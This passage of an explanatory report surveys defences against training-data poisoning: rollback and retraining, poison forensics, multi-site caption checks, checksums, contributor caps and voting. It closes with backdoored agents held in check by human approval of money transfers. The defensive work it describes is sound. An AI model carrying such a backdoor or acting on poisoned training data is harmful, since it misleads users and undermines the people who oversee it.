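Suppose the provider saves a copy of its data and its spam filter every night. In June, it discovers that messages with a certain footer always get through, and it finds from its records that the footer first appeared in the training data on 3 April. It can return to the spam filter of 2 April at once, then remove the spammer's messages from the data and retrain. Until the retrained filter is ready, it has to use one that has learned nothing from two months of new spam.

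Marshall and colleagues recommended planning for both quarantining the malicious data and returning to an earlier model. NIST also describes "poison forensics", a technique for tracing an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. It could help if the spammer's messages shared no obvious footer.

Returning to an earlier copy depends on somebody noticing the attack. If the attack began before the oldest copy was saved, the provider has no clean version to restore. Rebuilding a spam filter that retrains every night takes little computing, but pretraining a large language model again is very expensive, so its developer may prefer to weaken the bad behaviour with further training.

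### Which defences suit a web-scale corpus

Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare its pages with, and nobody checks changes to them. They suggest that developers accept a caption for a picture only if it appears on many websites. An attacker would then need many websites, which is the Sybil problem again. The rule would also discard genuine information that only one site publishes.

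| Defence | What supports it | Use for a web-scale corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Professional advice and a small experiment on weighting | Practical for a page's address and date, but not for who wrote a comment on it |
| Cap on each contributor | A proof about the averaging detector, if the cap really limits the attacker's share | Weak, because one person can use many sites |
| Delay and random snapshot times | Calculations from Wikipedia's edit history | Useful for sources with active moderators |
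| Voting by time period | A proof, if the dates are reliable | Expensive, because it needs many models |
| Checksums | Cryptography, and a measurement of how many pictures they reject | Practical for lists of web addresses, at the cost of many harmless pictures |
| Splitting by example and voting | A proof, with experiments on up to 1.28 million pictures | Possible for fine-tuning, but very costly for pretraining |
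| Rollback and retraining | Professional advice | Possible, but expensive for large models |

NIST says detecting poisoned data in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". Besides checksums and filtering, it advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted component and to design applications so that a malicious output can do less harm. For example, a developer worried about a backdoor in an agent could require a person's approval before the agent transfers money.
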